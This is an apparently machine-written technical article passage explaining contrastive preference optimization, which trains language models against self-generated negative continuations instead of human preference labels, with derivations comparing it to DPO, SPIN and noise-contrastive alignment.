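# Training language models on self-generated negative continuations instead of human preference labels

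## Next-token training, preference labels, and how a negative can replace the label

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Training on self-generated negatives starts with an opening text, the passage that followed it in a dataset, and one or more rival passages produced by a program. The training adjusts the network so that the real passage becomes more probable relative to the rivals. The mathematics comes from training on human preferences, but here no person compares the passages. *Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Feng, Rawal and colleagues, 2025) proposes one version, contrastive preference optimization (CPO), as an inexpensive addition to ordinary training.

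The opening text is the prompt, $x$, and the text after it is a continuation, $y$. The true continuation is the one in the dataset. A negative is a continuation that training treats as worse than the true one, although nobody has judged it.

### Next-token training and exposure bias

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A model with adjustable parameters $\theta$ gives a continuation of $T$ tokens the probability

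$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before it. In pre-training, developers run the model over a vast body of documents, more than 15 trillion tokens in the case of Llama 3 according to Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, and adjust $\theta$ so that each true next token becomes more probable. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does the same with a much smaller set $\mathcal{D}$ of example prompts and answers. It minimizes

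$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the examples.

Every token in this loss comes from the dataset. Raising the probability of the true token at some position takes probability away from the other tokens there. But the loss covers only single steps away from the human text, so it doesn't include what the model would write three sentences after departing from that text. Zeng and colleagues describe the result as "mode covering", which means the trained model spreads its probability widely enough to include everything in the examples, and may include much else.

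When the model generates text, each new token depends on tokens the model itself produced, not on true text. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) warned that errors could accumulate quickly because of this difference from training, and proposed gradually replacing true tokens with generated ones during training. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) called the problem exposure bias, because in training a model sees only words that branch off the true text. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) raises the same concern about supervised fine-tuning, where small errors add up to a deviation that grows with the length of the text.

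A simple calculation shows why people took this seriously. If a model has a 1% chance of straying from sensible text at each token and never recovers, about 87% of its 200-token answers will go wrong somewhere. Researchers have disagreed about the assumption that it never recovers. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) measured how much models' continuations improved when they followed real text instead of the models' own output. The continuations improved, but the damage from self-generated text was limited and did not seem to grow as generation went on. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) used a measure from imitation learning, the study of systems that copy an expert's behaviour, and reported that errors do accumulate.

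The mismatch between training text and a model's own text certainly exists, but recent work has not settled how large it is. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) describes Qwen3-4B, a small model that its developers had trained on text from two much larger ones. The model's next-token probabilities behaved differently on its own text than on its teachers', which the paper interprets as rapid accumulation of error. Zeng and colleagues cite a proof that any model exactly minimizing the SFT loss would have guarantees that do not weaken with length. Neural networks do not reach the exact minimum in practice, and Zeng and colleagues know of no study of what effect the shortfall has. A method that beats SFT may therefore owe its gains to something other than correcting exposure bias.

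One current remedy, on-policy distillation, requires a stronger model to supply the target for every token the smaller model writes. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) explains that the supervision then applies to text the smaller model actually produces. Preference training also supervises the model's own outputs, but it scores each output as a whole, and the supervision traditionally comes from people.

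### What a preference label is

A preference label records which of two outputs a person judged better for a given prompt. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The labeller prefers an apology with a reason and a new date to the advice "Just say you were busy".

In practice, labellers often see more than two outputs. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked people to choose the best of four, because someone who has read the prompt can consider extra options with little extra effort. They asked for a choice rather than a score because people had trouble scoring consistently on an absolute scale. Five thousand choices were enough to change the style of a model's prose; for summarization they used 60,000. The researchers themselves picked the same option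 only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

OpenAI scaled this up for InstructGPT, its early instruction-following model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers per prompt. The dataset had 33,000 prompts, each yielding between six and 36 pairs. Any two contractors agreed about 73% of the time.

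Ouyang and colleagues used the labels in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first fine-tuned the model on answers that labellers had written. Next they trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a labeller would prefer. Finally they had the language model produce answers, scored these with the reward model, and adjusted the language model towards higher scores. Even without the labelling, the pipeline takes a lot of computation because it runs several networks and generates new text throughout.

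### From comparisons to the DPO loss

To train on comparisons one needs a formula that connects a hidden score to an observed choice. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward, a number for how good continuation $y$ is after prompt $x$. Write $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser. The probability that a labeller prefers $y_w$ is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

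where $\succ$ means "is preferred to" and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing.

RLHF fits $r$ to the labels, then trains the language model to maximize average reward minus a penalty, weighted by a coefficient $\beta$, for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reference model is a frozen copy, normally of the model after SFT. Without the penalty, the language model could start producing text on which the reward model was never accurate, or produce only a few high-scoring answers.

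Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. For any reward, the best model under the penalty has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. It runs over every possible continuation, so nobody can compute it. Solving the equation for the reward, however, gives

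$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

and the awkward term depends on the prompt alone. It is the same for winner and loser, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only their difference, so it cancels. With the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the ideal $\pi^*$, what remains of the reward is

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

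This is the implicit reward of a continuation: $\beta$ times the log of its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the reference model. It is positive if training has made the continuation more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if less. The loss for direct preference optimization (DPO) puts implicit rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula:

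$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

where the average $\mathbb{E}$ now runs over a set of prompts with a winner and a loser each.

At the start, the two models are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, or 0.69. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and training doubles the probability of the winner and halves that of the loser. The difference in implicit reward becomes $\log 4$, the formula gives the winner an 80% chance of being preferred, and the loss falls to 0.22. Each step raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, giving the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward still puts in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weighting the language model can degenerate.

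### Declaring the dataset text the winner

DPO needs a prompt, a winner and a loser, but its formula doesn't depend on how the winner and loser were chosen. Feng and colleagues therefore always use the true continuation as the winner, so only the loser has to be generated, and a program can do that. They reinterpret $r$ as a reward for language quality rather than human preference, and they extend the loss to compare one true continuation with several negatives at once. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Zeng and colleagues class as a way of learning from demonstrations, makes the same substitution with one negative per prompt and generates new negatives from the latest model after each round.

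When two answers are sampled from a model, a person has to decide which is better, and that decision provides the information for training. With a self-generated negative, the true continuation always counts as the better one, so whatever the model learns has to come from how the two texts differ. The method of generating the negative therefore matters a great deal, and Feng and colleagues tried four.

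Their paper includes the question "When did Virgin Australia start operating?" from Dolly, a public dataset of instructions and responses. The table shortens the dataset's answer, and the negatives are invented examples of what each procedure could produce.

| Continuation | How it comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| True continuation | Taken from the dataset | Virgin Australia commenced services on 31 August 2000 as Virgin Blue. |
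| Autoregressive negative | The model writes its own answer to the prompt, token by token | Virgin Australia began flying in 2004 as a regional carrier based in Perth. |
| Batch negative | The true continuation of another prompt in the same training batch | The capital of the United States is Washington, DC. |
| Token-resampled negative | The model independently redraws some tokens of the true continuation | Virgin Australia commenced services on 31 October 2000 as Virgin Atlantic. |
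| Truncation negative | The true continuation stops at a random point, and an end-of-sequence token follows | Virgin Australia commenced services on |

Feng and colleagues call the token-resampled negative "meanfield" and redraw 15% of the tokens. Batch negatives are misplaced human text, and truncation negatives are human text cut short. Only the autoregressive negative is written entirely by the model, so only it bears directly on exposure bias. But it risks false negatives, where training lowers the probability of a continuation as good as the true one. This would have happened if the model had given the right date in a good sentence.

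Training without labellers still requires true continuations, which somebody had to write. Zeng and colleagues note that demonstrations typically cost more to obtain than preference labels. The saving is therefore clearest where the text already exists, as with web documents and published instruction datasets.

### Earlier work, and another method called CPO

Feng and colleagues relate their method, CPO, to noise-contrastive estimation, which Gutmann and Hyvärinen introduced in 2010. Noise-contrastive estimation fits a model by training it to tell real data from artificial noise. Any reasonable language model can already do that, so CPO rewards the model for telling them apart better than the reference model does.

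Bakhtin, Gross and colleagues (2019), in *Real or Fake?*, trained a separate network to distinguish human passages from machine continuations of the same context. It was right about 92% of the time on books and 88% on news. Classifying the passages by the probabilities an ordinary language model assigned them was little better than chance, at 57% and 51%. Machine-written negatives evidently contained information that next-token training had not used, though this study used it to train a detector rather than the generator.

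In the same year, *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) changed how the generator was trained. It added a penalty, $-\log(1-p)$, on the probability $p$ of an unwanted token, including tokens that repeated earlier phrases in the model's own continuations. A fixed rule identified the repeats, so this method also needed no labels, but it could correct only faults for which someone had written a rule. *The Cringe Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022) handled broader faults, such as toxic or contradictory replies, by contrasting each token of a bad reply with a likely alternative from the model. It used human annotations, or a classifier trained on them, to identify the bad replies.

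CPO is also the abbreviation for *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, an earlier method for machine translation by Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), and other papers, such as *InPars+* (2025) on search systems, use it in that sense. Xu and colleagues take a human reference translation and two machine translations, score all three with automatic quality models, and train the model to prefer the best to the worst. They drop the reference model from the loss and add a next-token term for the winner. They had reason to let the human text be the loser, because for translations into English the two quality models scored their own system's output above the human reference 73% and 60% of the time. Feng and colleagues' CPO always makes the dataset text the winner, and from here on CPO refers only to their method.

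## The training objective: one true continuation against several negatives

DPO compares one preferred response with one rejected response. CPO compares the true continuation with several negatives at once, 11 in most of the experiments by Feng and colleagues, and trains the model to pick out the true one. They derive the loss in an appendix from the same penalized reward objective as DPO.

### Deriving the loss

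Let $y_1$ be the true continuation of the prompt $x$ and $y_2, \dots, y_K$ the negatives, so that $K$ counts all the candidates. The starting point is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

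$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. In an earlier draft, Feng and colleagues mention automatic text scores such as ROUGE and BLEU as possible rewards, but CPO never computes $r$.

Rafailov and colleagues prove in a few lines which model is best under this objective. They put both terms under one average and divide by $-\beta$, which turns the maximum into a minimum:

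$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right] = \min_{\pi}\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big) - \log Z(x),$$

where, as before, $\pi^*(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, only the divergence matters, and it reaches zero exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$.

So far this is the argument for DPO. The new step extends the Bradley–Terry model from two candidates to $K$:

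$$P(y_1 \text{ is the best of } K \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

The earlier draft explains why the formula concerns only the best candidate: the negatives may have no natural order among themselves. (A version of CPO for ranked negatives exists too.) Rewriting the rewards as log-ratios makes $Z(x)$ cancel, just as in DPO. Each reward becomes the implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$, and the loss is

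$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_j)}}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\Big(1 + \sum_{j=2}^{K} e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_j) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_1)}\Big)\right].$$

Feng and colleagues call the formula a loss but print it without the minus sign, which makes it a log-likelihood to be maximized. Minimizing it as printed would train the model to prefer the negatives. With $K=2$, the corrected loss is exactly the DPO loss.

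### The weight of each negative

Let $p_j$ be the chance that the current implicit rewards give candidate $j$ of being the true one:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_j)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_k)}}.$$

Differentiating the loss for one prompt gives the direction in which a training step moves the parameters:

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = \beta\sum_{j=2}^{K} p_j\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x)\big].$$

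For each negative $j$, training lowers the probability of that negative and raises that of the true continuation, both with weight $p_j$. The weights of all the negatives add up to $1-p_1$, so the update shrinks as the model gets better at picking out the true continuation. If a negative begins with the same tokens as the true continuation, the two gradients for those tokens cancel, and that negative affects training only from the first token that differs.

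When training starts, every implicit reward is zero, so every $p_j$ is $1/K$. The first step of CPO therefore weights all negatives equally, and a fluent answer with one wrong date gets the same weight as a passage about an unrelated subject. Feng and colleagues describe negatives borrowed from other prompts as easy to tell apart from the true continuation, and token-resampled negatives as hard, because the model tends to give the resampled ones high probabilities.

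In ordinary contrastive learning, a network gives each candidate a score, such as how well a caption matches an image, and the loss exponentiates that score. A negative that scores five points below another gets $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, of the other's weight, so easy negatives count for little from the outset. CPO instead exponentiates the change in log-probability since the reference model, which is zero at the start of training however improbable the text is.

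Without the reference model, the loss would compare the raw probabilities of whole passages. An irrelevant continuation with a log-probability 30 units below another's would get about a ten-trillionth of the other's weight, and short texts would have a large advantage, since every extra token lowers the total. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, by Chen, He and colleagues, tests removing the reference model from InfoNCA, a close relative of CPO that learns from numerical ratings. The starting model scored 6.45 on MT-bench, a set of conversation questions that GPT-4 grades out of ten. Training raised the score to 7.63 with the reference model and lowered it to 4.65 without it. Adding a next-token term for the dataset text to the version without the reference model reversed most of the drop, bringing the score to 7.15.

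Weighting the negatives equally can waste training effort on passages the model would almost never write. Halving the probability of a one-in-a-billion passage improves the loss as much as halving the probability of a plausible error, but it frees almost no probability for other text and so barely changes what the model writes.

The weights diverge as training proceeds. Suppose $K=12$ and $\beta=5$, and the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of the true continuation has risen by 0.2. The log-ratios of six unrelated negatives have fallen by 0.2, while those of five negatives that share most of their words with the true text have risen by 0.1. Each of the five similar negatives now has a weight of 0.125, compared with 0.028 for each unrelated one. In CPO, a hard negative is one whose probability is hard to lower in training relative to that of the true text.

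The logarithm in the loss also weakens the push to widen the gap between the winner's score and the loser's as that gap grows. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, considered a simpler loss for SPIN, the loser's score minus the winner's. That loss has no lower limit, so continued training would push the loser's score towards minus infinity. They chose the logistic loss instead, which flattens out as the gap grows. CPO's loss flattens in the same way.

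### Several negatives in one comparison

Another way to use 11 negatives is to sum 11 separate DPO losses. Each negative would then start with weight 1/2 and the true continuation with a total weight of 5.5, compared with 1/12 and 11/12 in CPO. Each negative's weight in the sum would depend only on that negative and the true continuation, whereas in CPO the negatives share their weight, so if one becomes much more probable, the others count for less.

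Chen, He and colleagues provide some evidence on which works better. They used about 64,000 prompts, each with four answers that GPT-4 had rated from 0 to 10. InfoNCA turns the ratings into target probabilities with a temperature $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the highest-rated answer gets all the probability, which gives the CPO loss. Their default $\alpha$ was 0.01, so an answer rated a tenth of a point above another got 22,000 times its weight. The loss was therefore nearly CPO's, with the highest-rated answer in place of the true continuation.

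InfoNCA scored 7.63 on MT-bench, compared with 7.22 for DPO trained on the best answer paired with each of the other three. However, when evaluators compared each model's answers with those of ordinary DPO, the paired version won 58.1% of the time and InfoNCA 56.9%. Increasing the number of answers per prompt from two to four raised InfoNCA's MT-bench score from 7.38 to 7.63. The gains from extra answers look real but modest, and the best answer was chosen using GPT-4 ratings, which CPO doesn't have.

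Extra negatives also require more computation. With 11 negatives, the model processes 12 continuations for every prompt, instead of the one in next-token training. Feng and colleagues still describe the overhead during training as very small because it comes only from a larger batch.

### A worked example

With $K=12$ and $\beta=5$, the settings Feng and colleagues used most, the loss starts at $\ln 12 = 2.485$. The table shows how the loss changes with the log-ratios.

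| Log-ratio of the true continuation | Log-ratio of every negative | Chance given to the true continuation | Loss | Weight of each negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.3% | 2.485 | 0.083 |
| +0.2 | 0 | 19.8% | 1.62 | 0.073 |
| 0 | −0.2 | 19.8% | 1.62 | 0.073 |
| +0.2 | −0.2 | 40.2% | 0.91 | 0.054 |
| −0.2 | −0.6 | 40.2% | 0.91 | 0.054 |

In the second row, the true continuation has become 22% more probable, since $e^{0.2} = 1.22$. Multiplying its log-ratio of 0.2 by $\beta$ gives an implicit reward of 1, so the loss is $-\ln[e/(e+11)] = 1.62$. If each of the 11 negatives also becomes 18% less probable, the loss falls to $-\ln[e/(e+11e^{-1})] = 0.91$.

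The last row has the same loss, but the true continuation is 18% less probable than it was at the start. The loss depends only on the gap between the true continuation and the negatives, and a model can widen that gap by lowering the probability of the negatives faster than that of the true continuation.

These changes are small, since a log-ratio of 0.2 spread over a continuation of 100 tokens changes the probability of each token by about 0.2%. The chance given to the true continuation reaches 99% once the gap is 1.4, when training has changed the probability of the true text relative to a negative by a factor of four. Beyond that the gradient almost vanishes. Chen, He and colleagues used a default $\beta$ of 0.01, at which the gap of 0.4 in the last two rows would have to be 200 to have the same effect on the loss. A large $\beta$ therefore makes the loss sensitive to small changes and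 shrinks the gradient early in training.

### What the loss converges to

The derivation from rewards determines the form of the loss but not which reward the model will learn. In DPO, the model learns the reward from the labellers' choices, including their disagreements. Because the true continuation always wins in CPO, the reward must come from another source, which we can identify using noise-contrastive estimation.

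Suppose somebody draws one continuation from the distribution of the dataset, $p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)$, and $K-1$ from the distribution of the negatives, $p_{\text{neg}}(y\mid x)$, then shuffles them. If candidate $j$ is the one from the dataset, the probability of this particular set of texts is

$$p_{\text{data}}(y_j\mid x)\prod_{k\neq j}p_{\text{neg}}(y_k\mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(y_j\mid x)}{p_{\text{neg}}(y_j\mid x)}\prod_{k=1}^{K}p_{\text{neg}}(y_k\mid x).$$

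The product on the right is the same for every $j$, so by Bayes' rule the probability that candidate $j$ came from the dataset is its ratio $p_{\text{data}}/p_{\text{neg}}$ divided by the sum of these ratios over all candidates.

The CPO loss scores the model's guess $p_j$ against the true origin, and its average is lowest when the guess equals this chance. At that point $e^{\hat r_\theta}$ is proportional to $p_{\text{data}}/p_{\text{neg}}$, up to a factor that depends on the prompt alone. Writing out the implicit reward and solving for the model gives

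$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{neg}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Training raises a text's probability to the extent that the text is likelier to come from the dataset than from the procedure that makes the negatives. Feng and colleagues call $r$ a reward for language quality, but the learned $r$ measures which of the two sources a text is likelier to come from. This matches quality only where the sources differ in quality.

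The exponent $1/\beta$ controls how much the model's probabilities change. If a continuation is 32 times as probable in the dataset as among the negatives, $\beta=1$ multiplies its probability by 32 before rescaling, while $\beta=5$ only doubles it. The table applies the formula to an invented prompt with three possible continuations.

| Continuation | Reference model | Dataset | Negatives | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 5 |
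|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 30% | 74% | 56% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 30% | 22% | 29% |
| C | 20% | 10% | 40% | 4% | 15% |

The reference model already gave B the right probability, and CPO lowers it. With $\beta=1$, the result favours A more than the dataset does. The optimum of CPO generally differs from the data distribution, which is the target of next-token training. The two are the same if the negatives come from the reference model itself and $\beta=1$, because $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $p_{\text{neg}}$ then cancel.

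### What the result assumes

The theory behind this formula comes from *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (Ma and Collins, 2018). They trained a model to rank the real item above sampled ones, which avoids the sum over all possible outputs needed to normalize a score. They subtract the log-probability of the noise from the score, so that at the optimum the normalized score equals the data distribution. CPO subtracts $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ instead, and divides the influence of the ratio by $\beta$. The same argument about the optimum applies, but the optimal model is different.

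They prove that the estimate converges to the right answer as the data grow, for any fixed number of negatives, even one. But using more negatives can improve accuracy. Once there are enough, the excess error over ordinary maximum likelihood shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of their number. On the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text, their medium-sized model had a test perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 83.2 with 200 negatives and 81.7 with 1,600, compared with 82.7 for maximum likelihood. Those models chose single words from a vocabulary, whereas CPO uses 11 negatives to represent all the passages that could follow a prompt, so the guarantee for any fixed number is only limited reassurance.

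The proof requires a model flexible enough to express the right answer. Rafailov and colleagues show that a language model can express any reward, up to a shift that depends on the prompt, even though its probabilities must add up to one. If the reference model gives every text some probability, the shifted reward equals $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for some model $\pi$. Their result does not establish whether a real network reaches that $\pi$.

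The negative distribution must also give nonzero probability to any text that the dataset could contain. If $p_{\text{neg}}$ is zero for some true continuation, the ratio is infinite and the loss keeps falling however large the implicit reward becomes. This happens easily. When Feng and colleagues sample negatives from the model, they allow only the 50 most probable tokens at each position, so a human answer with even one token outside those 50 could never appear as a negative. The proof also assumes that the negatives are independent of the true continuation, but truncation and token-resampled negatives are made from it.

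Finally, the theory assumes unlimited data, whereas Feng and colleagues trained on 7,505 instructions from Dolly, with one true answer each. If each prompt has a fixed set of negatives, a sufficiently flexible network can push the loss towards zero at any value of $\beta$ by memorizing which answers are true. Their training stopped after 1,000 steps or fewer, so the formula is best read as the direction in which training pushes the model, not where the model ends up.

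### Noise-contrastive alignment

Because CPO constrains only gaps, it doesn't determine where the freed probability goes. Chen, He and colleagues illustrate this with four possible answers, A to D, whose rewards are 10, 3, 7 and 0. The model initially gives them probabilities of 40%, 50%, 5% and 5%, for an average reward of 5.85. Training uses only the pair A and B, with A as the winner.

| Outcome | A | B | C | D | Average reward |
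|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner rises | 60% | 30% | 5% | 5% | 7.25 |
| Both fall, C gains | 20% | 10% | 65% | 5% | 6.85 |
| Both fall, D gains | 20% | 10% | 5% | 65% | 2.65 |

DPO gives all three outcomes the same loss because the gap between the log-ratios of A and B is 0.916 in each. CPO with one negative also gives them the same loss. The outcome depends on how the network generalizes to answers outside the comparison.

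Their alternative, noise-contrastive alignment (NCA), judges one text at a time. The model has to say whether a single text came from the target distribution or the reference model. With the true continuation as the only winner, the loss for a prompt becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)\big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\log\sigma\big(-\hat r_\theta(x,y_j)\big).$$

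NCA's sum includes the true continuation, so the loss pushes its probability both up and down. At the start, when all the implicit rewards are zero, the combined gradient points the same way as CPO's and is half as large. The losses diverge later. In NCA, but not in CPO, the pushes on the true continuation balance at a fixed implicit reward, $\ln K$, regardless of the negatives. With $K=12$ and $\beta=5$, the true continuation is then 1.64 times as probable as under the reference model. If its probability falls below the starting level, the upward push grows stronger.

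The anchor depends on a stronger assumption. Ma and Collins show that a classifier judging single texts converges to the right answer only if its scores are already normalized for every prompt. In a small counterexample where the true odds between two outputs are 1 to 3, the classifier estimates them as 3 to 7, while the ranking version recovers the true odds. A language model meets the condition automatically when $\beta=1$, but generally not at other values. Violating it may do little harm in practice. On the small Penn Treebank network, Ma and Collins's classifier did better than their ranking model, with a perplexity of 104.8 against 110.6, apparently because the network had learned to normalize its scores approximately.

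The better loss seems to depend on the task. When Chen, He and colleagues trained Mixtral-8×7B on pairs of answers to reasoning problems, DPO lowered its average score on eight reasoning, coding and mathematics benchmarks from 56.3 to 50.1, while NCA raised it to 57.9. In their experiment on general instructions, InfoNCA scored slightly higher than NCA on MT-bench, at 7.63 against 7.52. They suggest that staying close to the preferred answer matters most where good answers are rare, as in mathematics. CPO also treats its winner as a text worth reproducing, which is a reason to try NCA's anchor with self-generated negatives. However, these experiments used only answers that already had ratings or preferences.

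## Negatives sampled from the model itself

An autoregressive negative is an answer the model might give, so lowering its probability changes what the model writes. Feng and colleagues call their synthetic negatives very noisy unless a model generates them autoregressively. But after SFT, a model also writes good answers, and training treats those as negatives too.

### One round of training

A round begins with a model already trained on the dataset by next-token prediction, for 2,000 steps in most of Feng and colleagues' experiments. A copy of this model serves as the reference model. The model then generates continuations for each prompt by top-k sampling with $k=50$, which draws each token from the 50 most probable after rescaling their probabilities to add up to one. The program stores these continuations with the true one, and CPO training then begins.

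Feng and colleagues describe generating the negatives as a one-time offline step. The negatives come from a fixed model, so training doesn't change them. With 11 negatives for each of 7,505 prompts, the model has to generate about 83,000 continuations. A run of 1,000 steps with 64 prompts per step goes through the dataset eight or nine times. Unlike RLHF, the method can reuse the same negatives on each pass and needs to compute their probabilities under the reference model only once.

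Sampling negatives still takes considerable time, because a model generates text one token at a time but can process all the tokens of a stored text in parallel. The stored negatives also go out of date as the model changes, so SPIN samples new ones after each round.

Chen and colleagues, who developed SPIN, give an example of how one round of training changed a model's answer. The prompt asks how most commuters in Southampton travel. The dataset's answer includes a disclaimer about having no current data and lists buses as historically the most popular choice. After SFT, the model generated an answer in which 55% of commuters drive and 23% use public transport, figures that were probably made up. After one round of SPIN, its answer described the city's buses, trains and ferries without any percentages.

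That round used 50,000 prompts and raised the model's average on six benchmarks by 2.66 points. A second and third pass of ordinary SFT over the full dataset of 200,000 dialogues added no more than one point. By training with the negatives, the model evidently learned something from the data that it did not learn from repeated next-token training.

### A mixture of the reference model and the data

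The optimum derived in the previous section depends on the ratio $p_{\text{data}}/p_{\text{neg}}$. If the negatives are unrestricted samples from the reference model, $p_{\text{neg}}=\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the formula becomes

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}=\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1-1/\beta}\;p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)^{\,1/\beta}.$$

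This is a geometric mixture, a weighted average of the two log-probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. With $\beta=5$, the reference model has a weight of 0.8 and the data 0.2. This result follows from Feng and colleagues' loss, though they do not state it. Chen and colleagues prove it for SPIN, with one negative per prompt and a coefficient $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. Their proof assumes that training finds the global minimum and that the network can represent the mixture.

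The next table returns to the invented prompt with three possible continuations, now with negatives from the reference model.

| Continuation | Reference model | Dataset | Optimum, β = 5 | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 52% | 60% | 91% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| C | 20% | 10% | 18% | 10% | below 0.01% |

At $\beta=5$, the model moves a fifth of the way from the reference model to the data, measured in log-probabilities. At $\beta=1$ it reaches the data distribution, and below 1 it overshoots. *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses $\beta=0.1$, which gives the data a weight of 10 and the reference model a weight of −9. The optimum then exaggerates every difference between the dataset and the model's own writing.

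If SFT had matched the data distribution perfectly, the ratio would be one everywhere and the optimum would leave the model unchanged at any $\beta$. Training on negatives from the reference model can therefore correct only the mismatch with the data distribution that remains after SFT.

Picking out the true continuation is also much easier than writing it. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) points out that in SPIN, a higher implicit reward doesn't imply a higher probability. Suppose the reference model gives the true text a log-probability of −60 and each of 11 negatives −40. With $\beta=5$, training can reach 99% confidence in the true text by moving these values to −59.3 and −40.7. The model is still over 100 million times as likely to write any one of those negatives as the true text.

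### How top-k sampling breaks the assumption

The mixture requires negatives that follow the reference model's full distribution, and top-k sampling does not provide them. Let $S_t$ be the total probability that the reference model gives to its 50 most probable tokens at position $t$. The negatives then have the distribution

$$p_{\text{neg}}(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{S_t}$$

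if every token of $y$ is among the 50, and zero otherwise. What follows from this is again a derivation, which Feng and colleagues neither state nor test.

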